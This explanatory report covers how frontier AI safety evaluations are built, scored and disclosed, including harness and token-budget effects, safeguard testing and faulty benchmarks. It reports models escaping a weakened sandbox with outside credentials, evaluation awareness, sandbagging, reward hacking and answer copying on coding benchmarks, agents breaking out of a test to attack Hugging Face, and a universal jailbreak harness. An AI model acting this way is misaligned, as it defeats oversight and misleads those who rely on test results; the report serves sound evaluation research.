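# Reliability and Disclosure of Frontier AI Safety Evaluations

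## From a test run to a published safety claim

Developers run frontier AI safety evaluations to find out whether their most capable AI models could help someone cause great harm or could cause it through their own conduct. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all run them. Each company compares its results with a safety policy it wrote itself, decides whether and how to release the model, and publishes part of the evidence. People outside the companies depend heavily on this published evidence. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), details about the technology and its risks have come primarily from the companies.

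Testing used to consist of asking a model a question and judging its answer. Current models also work as agents, using tools, running commands and pursuing a task over many steps. A score therefore depends on much besides the model, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators publish a description of the whole setup with the result.

### The parts of an evaluation

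An evaluation gives an AI system tasks under set conditions and scores what it does. Readers first need to know which system was tested. In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model as two systems, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while Mythos is available to approved organisations. Mythos is therefore the better system to test for what the model can do, and Fable for what a member of the public could get from it.

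The harness consists of the prompts, tools, memory, retries and control logic that let the model work on a task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this "agent harness" from the "evaluation harness", which hands out tasks, records every step and adds up the grades. The environment is the computers, files and networks in which the model acts. In safety testing, it is usually a sandbox, an isolated system from which the model should not be able to reach anything real.

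A task has defined inputs and criteria for success. Testers run several trials of each task because a model does not behave identically each time. Each trial produces a transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did, and an outcome, the state of the environment at the end. What the model reports in the transcript can differ from the outcome. In Anthropic's example, an agent writes that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

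The scorer decides whether a run counts as a success or a violation. It may be a program, another model or a human expert. A program is cheap and consistent but can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. A model copes better with free text but can give different verdicts on the same run. A human expert is slow and expensive. The budget is the number of attempts and the amount of time, money and tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) that the testers allow. The harness and budget can determine whether a capability appears.

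Elicitation is the effort to bring out a system's strongest performance or worst behaviour in testing. Even a well-funded developer can fall short. In a review of its first year under its own safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best, or prompting for a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before or between its actions. Anthropic thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated what its systems could do was low.

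### Capability, alignment and safeguards

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. For example, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

An alignment evaluation tests what a model tends to do, for instance whether it deceives, cheats or exceeds its instructions. For the same release, Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Anthropic counted escaping as a fault, although in a capability test it would have been a success. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

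A safeguard evaluation tests how well filters, monitors and refusals stop misuse or harmful actions. Anthropic built an automated system that attacks the filters guarding its models against biological-weapons requests, and compared it with "bug bounties", in which outsiders earn rewards for getting past the same filters. The goal was for the automated system to find at least as much as all the bounty hunters combined, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records this goal as met in October 2026. The number of requests a filter blocks doesn't by itself measure its robustness. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early testing, which could be because its filter is more precise or because it misses more harmful requests. Anthropic's claim that the safeguards are as robust as before therefore needs separate evidence.

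Validity is the degree to which a score measures what people say it measures, and three problems often threaten it in this field. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut the task's author did not intend. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their conduct in real use harder to predict. The fall from 39% to 3.1% may therefore reflect better conduct, better detection of tests, or both. OpenAI's playbook sets out suitable designs for capability and safeguard tests but, in a footnote, leaves open how outside evaluators should test for misalignment.

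### One invented result, from the runs to the sentence

Suppose a developer worries that its new model could break into computer networks unaided. Its policy calls for stronger protection once a model can "break into well-defended networks without human guidance". The staff can't test for that directly, so they agree to treat success on half of a suite of 40 tasks as reaching the threshold. Each task is a small simulated network with a secret string on one machine, and a scoring program marks a success whenever the model submits the string. The model attempts each task five times, for a total of 200 runs.

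The program marks 62 runs as successes, but the transcripts show problems with the count. In two tasks a server never started, so all ten of those runs were bound to fail. In twelve other runs the model refused to attack. In six of the runs marked as successes, it found the string in a leftover log file without breaking into anything. Outsiders rarely see any of this, since it appears only in transcripts that the developer keeps. The staff can now choose between different scores, depending on how they count these runs.

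| Way of counting | Successes | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run, as the program marked it | 62 | 200 runs | 31% |
| Without broken tasks, log-file finds counted as failures | 56 | 190 runs | 29% |
| The same, leaving out refusals | 56 | 178 runs | 31% |
| Working tasks solved properly at least once in five trials | 22 | 38 tasks | 58% |

The first and third rows agree only because errors in opposite directions cancel. The last row measures something different. Engineers write "pass@k" for the chance of at least one success in k attempts and "pass^k" for the chance that all k succeed. With a 75% success rate per trial and independent trials, pass@3 is about 98% and pass^3 about 42%. A customer who wants a dependable assistant cares about pass^k, but pass@k matters to an attacker who can keep trying, so 58% is arguably the more relevant score for this threat.

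Analysts then interpret the result. If the 38 tasks were a random sample of the networks that matter, the usual 95% margin around 58% would run from about 42% to 74%. They are not a random sample, because the staff built them, and no security team was watching the simulated machines. One analyst could conclude that the model often gets into small, unguarded networks, another that nobody has yet shown it getting into a real one, and both would be right. Outside readers usually see only one interpretation, without the argument that preceded it.

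The choice of score determines whether the model crosses the agreed threshold of 50%, because it scores 29% by one measure and 58% by the other. If the staff never wrote down which measure the threshold refers to, they are choosing after seeing both results. The test suite may also be a poor proxy, since the policy covers well-defended networks and the suite contains none. Outsiders will learn the verdict and perhaps a score, but often not the rule used to get from one to the other.

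A committee then decides whether to release the model. Based on the 29% result, it judges that the model is below the threshold, and it adds a filter to block requests for working attack code as a precaution. The filter needs its own test. The committee also knows the launch date and what competitors are about to release. Engineers may keep adjusting the model after the test. People outside this process see only a product with a filter.

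The published sentence reads: "On our internal intrusion suite the model succeeded in 29% of attempts, and we judge that it does not reach our threshold." Nothing in it is false, but it leaves out the 58%, the broken tasks, the refusals and the budget, so a reader cannot tell how close the decision was.

### System cards, risk reports and safety frameworks

Sentences like this normally appear in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards, usually at release. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 places the model above one biological and chemical threshold and below the next. Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

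In a risk report, a developer uses evidence to argue how much overall risk its models pose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its case on misalignment with numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It then lists limitations, one of which is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Unlike a table of scores, this format lets a critic say which claim fails.

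A safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets out which safeguards are required at each capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability that calls for stronger measures. These policies began as voluntary promises. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for later laws in California, New York and the European Union, some of which now govern disclosure.

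Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. It sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to do unilaterally. It also provides for a risk report every three to six months, which Anthropic may redact. The chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision on whether each report is adequate.

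Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but still applied version 2's thresholds to a new model in September.

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, issued in September 2025, defines "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model without further protection could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 focuses on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. Under that version, Meta withholds a model it rates "high" risk until it has reduced the risk, and stops developing a model it rates "critical".

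Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026 and revised the wording of thresholds along the way, so "below the threshold" means little without a version number. The wording of a claim also matters, because failing to rule out a dangerous capability is different from concluding that a model has it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. By September 1, it wrote in *Path to Astra* that it believed Astra met the Critical threshold.

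A safety claim about a model can mislead readers about the company that built it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, 2026, reports that the model falls short of the threshold for AI-assisted research, but a securities filing of November 10 places the company past that threshold, based on what it expects from future models. The two are compatible because Anthropic's policy counts a doubling of the pace of AI progress whether the company observes it or expects it. Still, a customer who read only the card would have missed the more important news that Anthropic considered itself past the threshold.

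### The people outside, and what they need to know

Governments need to know whether to act on a model, for example by restricting it or warning hospitals and power companies, and whether the developer followed its own policy. Researchers need enough detail about tasks, harness, budget and scoring to check or repeat a result. Customers need to know how the version on sale will behave in their own systems. The public, which bears much of the risk without having bought anything, needs an honest overall verdict and some reason to trust whoever gives it.

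Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended heavy redactions in an outside study of how fast the company's research is speeding up. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he accepted that the redactions make the work harder for others to check, but argued that full disclosure would show competitors how to go faster. One proposed way around this conflict is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to its systems and staff. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to include this arrangement.

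The same study, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows why access to internal information matters. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that assesses frontier models, saw a private version of the August risk report and other internal data. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A reader of the public version would have found the second conclusion much harder to reach.

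A catastrophe would test a developer's preparedness as well as its models. Preparedness is the ability to prevent, detect, contain and respond to catastrophic harm from those models. It includes the models' alignment, monitoring, the isolation of test systems (sandboxing), and the people who can stop a run. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI concluded from the incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

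This raises two questions. How much can outsiders know about the danger a developer's models pose when the developer runs most of the tests and chooses most of what to publish? And when a new model scores better on alignment than the last one, how strongly does that suggest its developer is prepared for a catastrophe?

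## How the harness and the budget change what a test finds

A published success rate describes a model in one setup. When testers change the software around the model or let it work longer, the same model can score two or three times as high. Outside readers and the developer can therefore both mistake a weak setup for a weak model.

### Context and tools

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so before each step the harness sends it the context, a text containing the task and some record of what has happened so far. The context has a maximum length, and on a long task the record exceeds it. Some harnesses then delete the oldest messages (rolling truncation). Others replace the earlier steps with a summary written by the model (compaction). A harness may also discard the model's private reasoning after each step, so that the context contains the model's past actions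 but not the plan behind them.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of these choices on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates the average human tester's score at 48%.

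ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, later ran a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, in two harnesses (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and uses compaction. The best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, but they come from different reasoning settings, so it is fairer to compare the harnesses within each row of the table.

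| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The Provider Adapter gave higher scores at lower cost at every setting. It also nearly removed the effect of the reasoning setting, which changed Astra's scores by up to 45 points in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

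An agent's tools affect its score too. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Its maintainers, who run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard at Princeton, tested Claude Opus 4.5 with a standard harness called CORE-Agent and reported a score of 42%. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, and it scored 78%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* confirms his result and reports that the score rose to 95% after the maintainers corrected grading errors, so 36 points came from the harness and 17 from the scoring. The Claude Code run also cost less, at $87 compared with $169 for the CORE-Agent run, according to the leaderboard's pages for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Code*.

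Claude Code did not help every model. The older Opus 4.1 scored 51% with CORE-Agent and 42% with Claude Code. Anthropic's newer model therefore looked 9 points worse than its predecessor with CORE-Agent but 36 points better with Claude Code. The maintainers don't know why, but they suggest that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

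### Retries and the token budget

A harness can let a model submit more than one answer to a question. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 999 submissions per run. In half of the runs they told the model whether each answer was correct, and in the other half only that the system had saved it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmission added 25.2 points with correctness feedback and 9.3 without it. On three of the other four benchmarks, this feedback made no significant difference to eventual success. Testers who supply feedback should ask whether a real user would have it. Someone attacking a computer usually finds out quickly whether the attack worked, while someone following a laboratory protocol may not.

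Longer tasks also need more tokens. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that agents use thousands of tokens on tasks that would take a skilled person a minute and millions on tasks that would take an hour. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety. The Last Ones, one of AISI's cyber ranges (simulated networks for attack exercises), would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

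OpenAI's playbook cites a larger effect from AISI's work on cyber ranges, where raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still climbing at 100 million. The 59% is the gain over the smaller budget, not the share of attacks that models completed.

The token budget can also change how fast models appear to improve. AISI estimates each model's time horizon, defined here as the length of cyber task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the most capable models, the estimate rises from about 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget increases from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gain more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A government that tracked progress with the smaller budget would underestimate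 both what models can do now and how fast they are improving.

### Three claims and their harnesses

OpenAI's playbook argues that testers should decide what they want to claim before they choose a harness, and it separates three claims.

A claim of capability under strong elicitation describes what a system can do when testers try to get the best out of it. Testing such a claim requires the strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget a capable user would have. OpenAI's example is GPT-5.5, which did better on the company's own cyber ranges with compaction than without it. A harness without compaction would therefore have understated the danger. The cyber-range section of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card gives a combined pass rate of 93.33% and does not mention compaction, so someone who read only the card would not learn that the result depends on it.

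To show that one system outperforms another, testers run a controlled comparison. They keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same and use either one shared harness or a small set chosen in advance. OpenAI cites METR's time-horizon measurements as an example. When METR expanded its task set and moved to new testing software, it announced the change and retested models so that differences in scores would reflect the models rather than changes to the test.

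The third claim is that safeguards can withstand attack. To test it, testers need the strongest attack harness that the adversary in question could plausibly build. For GPT-5.5, AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that reapplied the jailbreak at every turn, even after a block. The attack drew forbidden material from the model for every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. Testers who typed in requests by hand might have reported much stronger safeguards. But if the worry is about amateurs, a test with an expert's tools and an enormous budget will exaggerate the risk.

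These results support different claims. Astra's 62.7% result is suitable for comparing Astra with Sol, but it is a poor measure of what Astra can do with the features its developer built for it.

### Why the score is a lower bound

When a model genuinely completes a task, it shows that it can do so in that setup, but a failure is less informative because the model may have lacked the ability, run out of tokens or lost track of an earlier discovery when the harness deleted it. Some of these failures would be successes in an ideal setup. If a score is still rising with the budget, the playbook therefore recommends that evaluators report it as performance under that harness and budget, and call it a lower-bound estimate. It treats avoidable under-elicitation, which means failing to bring out an ability the system has, as a measurement error.

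The argument assumes that the successes are real and that the harness gives no help the user in question would lack. Reward hacking and faulty scoring can push a score above the true figure. McFadyen and colleagues' feedback on correct answers would violate the second assumption in many settings. They also credit a run as soon as any submission is right, even if the model later abandons the right answer for a wrong one, so their curves can't fall as the budget grows. When they counted only the first or the last submission, success rates dropped on most benchmarks.

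Giving a model more tokens or reasoning effort can evidently stop helping past some point. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that testers commonly use with much larger ones. On FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, a tenfold increase to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points, though they used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. On two software-engineering benchmarks, whose usual budgets are already large, the gain was about one point or less. On HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions, it was 0.3 points. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, reports no improvement from raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5.6 Terra.

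Even when extra tokens help, the gains shrink as the budget grows. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four kept improving, but after the range where they improved fastest, they gained less from each further tenfold increase. Testers can check whether the curve flattens by scoring a system at several budgets. A flat curve is better evidence of a limit than a single low score, but it describes only the harness tested, because a time limit or poor memory management can also flatten it.

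### Repeated attempts and their price

Suppose each of an attacker's runs succeeds independently with probability p. All k runs fail with probability (1−p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1−(1−p)^k, the pass@k measure introduced earlier. The attacker needs 1/p runs on average to get a success, so if each run costs c, the expected cost per success is c/p.

Suppose a model breaks into a certain kind of network in 5% of runs, and each run costs $50. The expected cost per break-in is $50/0.05, or $1,000. Spending that on 20 runs gives a chance of 1−0.95^20, or about 64%, of at least one break-in. Raising the chance to 95% takes 59 runs and $2,950. A criminal group could easily afford either sum, so reporting the result as "the model succeeded in 5% of attempts" is misleadingly reassuring.

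The assumed $50 is reasonable. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. AISI did this work with Irregular, a security company that has proposed cost per success as a measure of whether an attack is economically feasible. Testers estimate it by dividing the cost of all attempts, including failures, by the number of successes. Cost per success is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as the model begins to succeed, and rises again once extra tokens only prolong runs that will fail anyway. An attacker would spend the least per success at the budget where this figure is lowest. Testers may still need a larger budget to find the hardest tasks the model can do, because about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million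 tokens.

The formula for k tries assumes that p is the same for every task, which is rarely true. OpenAI's system card gives AISI's results for GPT-5.5 on expert-level cyber tasks as 66.7% for a single attempt and 90.5% for at least one success in five. If the model had a 66.7% chance on every task, five attempts would give 99.6%. The margins of error are wide, but one would expect a shortfall if the model nearly always solves some tasks and hardly ever solves others. In the extreme case, an average of 5% could come from one task in twenty that the model always solves and nineteen that it never does, so retrying would not raise the score. Testers should apply the formula to each task separately and then average the results.

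Retrying also helps only if somebody can recognise the successful attempt. *InfoOrgBench* ran the same system three times on each task. Using the correct answers to pick the best run added 4.5 points, while combining the runs without the answers changed the score by at most half a point. A successful cyberattack is usually easy to recognise, but failed attempts can alert the defenders. OpenAI scores one of its cyber tests on single attempts, partly because a model that succeeds consistently may escape monitoring designed to catch repeated attempts.

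GPT-5.5 passed 93.33% of the scenarios on OpenAI's cyber ranges, where a scenario counts as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 trials. Under this rule, a scenario that the model solves in only 5% of trials would have a 56% chance of being passed. The figure is reasonable evidence of what a patient attacker might achieve, but weak evidence of how often a single attack would work.

### Testing with and without safeguards

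A test without safeguards shows what the model could contribute if its protections failed, for example if someone found a jailbreak, retrained the model to remove its refusals or stole its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A test with safeguards shows how much of this a user can get from the product. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers need to report both. A model may look safe with its safeguards on because it knows too little to be dangerous, and its developer may then rely on the same weak safeguards for a more capable successor. If developers test only the protected version, nobody knows how bad a breach would be.

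They illustrated this with four models that are now old. They had no access to unprotected versions, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough to pass the filters. To measure compliance, they rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Neither measurement alone would have shown the difference in risk.

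Turning off the filters is not always enough to measure capability, because training may have taught the model itself to refuse. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological filters disabled and still met so many refusals on one set of tasks that it could draw only limited conclusions. OpenAI gave AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a version with reduced refusals as well as one representative of the launch model. Earlier, in July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers and recorded tests on a model without safety training at only two, Anthropic and OpenAI.

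Results with safeguards go out of date quickly. AISI's experts took six hours to develop the universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, but AISI could not check the final ones because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. OpenAI says the final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from its other outside testing campaigns. This is useful evidence about known attacks, but weaker evidence about what experts would find with another six hours of work.

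To interpret a capability score, a reader therefore needs to know which version of the model the testers used, which protections were off, how many runs ended in refusals, which harness and tools the model had, how many attempts and tokens it got, and whether performance was still rising when testing stopped. For a safeguard result, the reader needs to know exactly how the filters were configured and what skill, time and tools the attackers had, because volunteers working for an afternoon and specialists working for a month could both report "no successful jailbreak".

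### Standard or tailored harnesses

Supporters of standard harnesses want scores they can compare across companies and over time. If each developer designs its own setup, a higher score may reflect better engineering around the model or a bigger budget. ARC Prize also argues that a truly general system ought to manage its own notes without software designed for it. There is also a practical argument for restricted tests. AISI acknowledges that its cap of 2.5 million tokens and its simple harness understate what models can do, but without the cap, models succeed so often on its present tasks that it can't calculate time horizons.

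Customers and attackers use whatever harness works best, not a standard one. A shared harness also may not treat all models equally, since on CORE-Bench the same one made Opus 4.1 look better than Opus 4.5. OpenAI recommends testing its models with the settings it uses in its own products, which benefits the company because those settings raise its scores. But they also raise scores for dangerous capabilities, where a higher result is unwelcome and may oblige the developer to add protection. A developer that uses its best harness for commercial benchmarks has no good excuse for using a weaker one to test for cyberattack capabilities.

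Results from a tailored harness should count for more when deciding whether a model is dangerous, because underestimating a model can harm people who had no say in the test. A standard harness is still better for tracking trends, provided that testers give old and new models the same range of budgets. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result, clearly labelled, which seems the right policy where testers can afford it.

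Tailoring does make outside evaluators more dependent on developers. A company can train its model to work with its own harness and knows which settings suit it, so an outsider starts at a disadvantage. OpenAI says it gives evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex. This helps them avoid a misleadingly low score, but they still rely on the company they are evaluating to tell them how to test its model well.

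## Broken tasks, faulty scoring and cheating

Even with a good harness and a generous budget, a score can be wrong because the test is faulty. A task may have no solution, a scorer may reject good work, or a model may get the answer without having the skill being tested. In 2026, audits found faults like these in a large share of the tasks in several well-known benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare their models.

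### Kinds of error

Most of these errors push a capability score in a predictable direction.

| Error | What happens | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable task | A file is missing, or the instructions contradict the scoring | Too low |
| Wrong answer key | The stored answer is false | Too low |
| Over-strict test | The scorer requires a detail that the task never mentions | Too low |
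| Lax test | The scorer accepts incomplete work | Too high |
| Leaked answer | The model saw the answer in training or can look it up during the test | Too high |
| Cheating | The model exploits a flaw in the task or scorer | Too high |
| Harness failure | The software breaks down and records a failure by the model | Too low |
| Judge error | The person or model grading a run misreads it | Either |
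| Analysis error | Correct results go into a faulty calculation | Either |

Harness failures are easy to overlook because they look like model failures in the results. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) examines twelve open-source harnesses in which language models search code for security flaws. Three treat a badly formatted or cut-off reply as "no vulnerability". A report without findings can therefore mean that the code is clean, that the model missed a flaw, or that the harness discarded the model's finding. An evaluation of hacking skill that used such a harness could record a formatting problem as a lack of ability.

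The table describes capability tests, where success is evidence of danger. Alignment tests usually count violations, so the same fault can have a different meaning. If a tool crashes before the model can misuse it, the run records no violation and the model looks better behaved than it is. Whether an error hides or exaggerates a danger therefore matters more for a safety decision than whether it raises or lowers the score.

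An error that hides a dangerous capability can lead a developer to release a model without the protection it needs, and the first sign of the mistake may be an attack. An error that makes a safe model look dangerous leads to a delay or an unnecessary filter, which the developer can undo after a better test. If an unprotected release of a dangerous model would do 50 times as much harm as needlessly holding back a safe one, holding the model back is the better choice whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. A few broken tasks could then change the decision by lowering the staff's estimate of that chance from 5% to 1%.

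Developers also have more reason to look for errors that raise a model's score on a weapons test than for errors that lower it. A surprisingly high score threatens a launch, so somebody will check it for bugs, but it is tempting to accept a surprisingly low score without checking because it is good news.

Overstating a model's capabilities is harmful too. It can lead to unnecessary filters that hinder doctors and security researchers, and staff who have seen several false alarms may dismiss a real one. An inflated score for last year's model can also make this year's model look like a smaller advance than it is.

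### Two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench, published in 2023, uses real bug reports from open-source projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. Many of the original tasks were faulty, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

By early 2026 the best scores on SWE-bench Verified had nearly stopped rising, going from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the models or the tasks were responsible by reviewing the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required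 particular implementation details. For example, one set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name not given in the task description, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description left out.

OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, which were more likely to be faulty, so the 59.4% cannot be applied to the whole benchmark. It represents 82 faulty tasks, or about 16% of the 500, and there may be more among the 362 tasks OpenAI did not choose. If no model could pass the 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, not far above the best model's 80.9%. Faults in the test may therefore explain much of the apparent slowdown.

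Models also passed some tasks they should have failed. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's chain of thought shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Errors in SWE-bench Verified could therefore raise or lower a model's score, and their net effect probably differed from model to model.

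OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, then a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had passed.

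The two reviews disagreed most about lax tests, which the engineers reported in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. These tests inflate scores, so relying on the agents alone would have meant underestimating the share of undeserved passes. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models were also inflating their scores by copying solutions from the projects' commit histories (records of past code changes).

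### What 30 broken tasks do to a score

Suppose 30 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are unsolvable and a model passes 63. The published score of 63% understates the model's ability, because it passed 90% of the 70 solvable tasks. If the developer's policy called for stronger safeguards at 75%, no model could reach the threshold, because a perfect one would score 70%.

This correction works only if every broken task is impossible to pass, which can't be true of SWE-Bench Pro. The agents' review marked 27.4% of its tasks as broken. If models had failed all of them, the best score would have been at most 72.6%, but the leading model scored 80.3%. At least 7.7 points of its score therefore came from tasks that OpenAI considers broken. The model might have submitted an incomplete fix that a lax test accepted, remembered the answer, or guessed an unstated detail. Testers need to know which tasks are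 broken and whether each one makes scores too high or too low, and then remove those tasks from both the passes and the total.

### Mathematics and a statistical search for bugs

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath's problems, most of which are unpublished, so the benchmark had neither SWE-bench's second-hand tests nor its public answers. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had found fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch then had people check them. In June it released a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, which addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems by correcting 135 and removing 12.

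According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly the same. The old version was therefore nearly as useful for identifying the best model, but it mostly understated how well models could do research-level mathematics.

Correcting invalid questions can also change model rankings sharply. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier revision of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems of which about 5% were invalid. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last before the revision and second afterwards, probably because most models get nearly everything right on GSM8K, so a few bad questions can determine their order.

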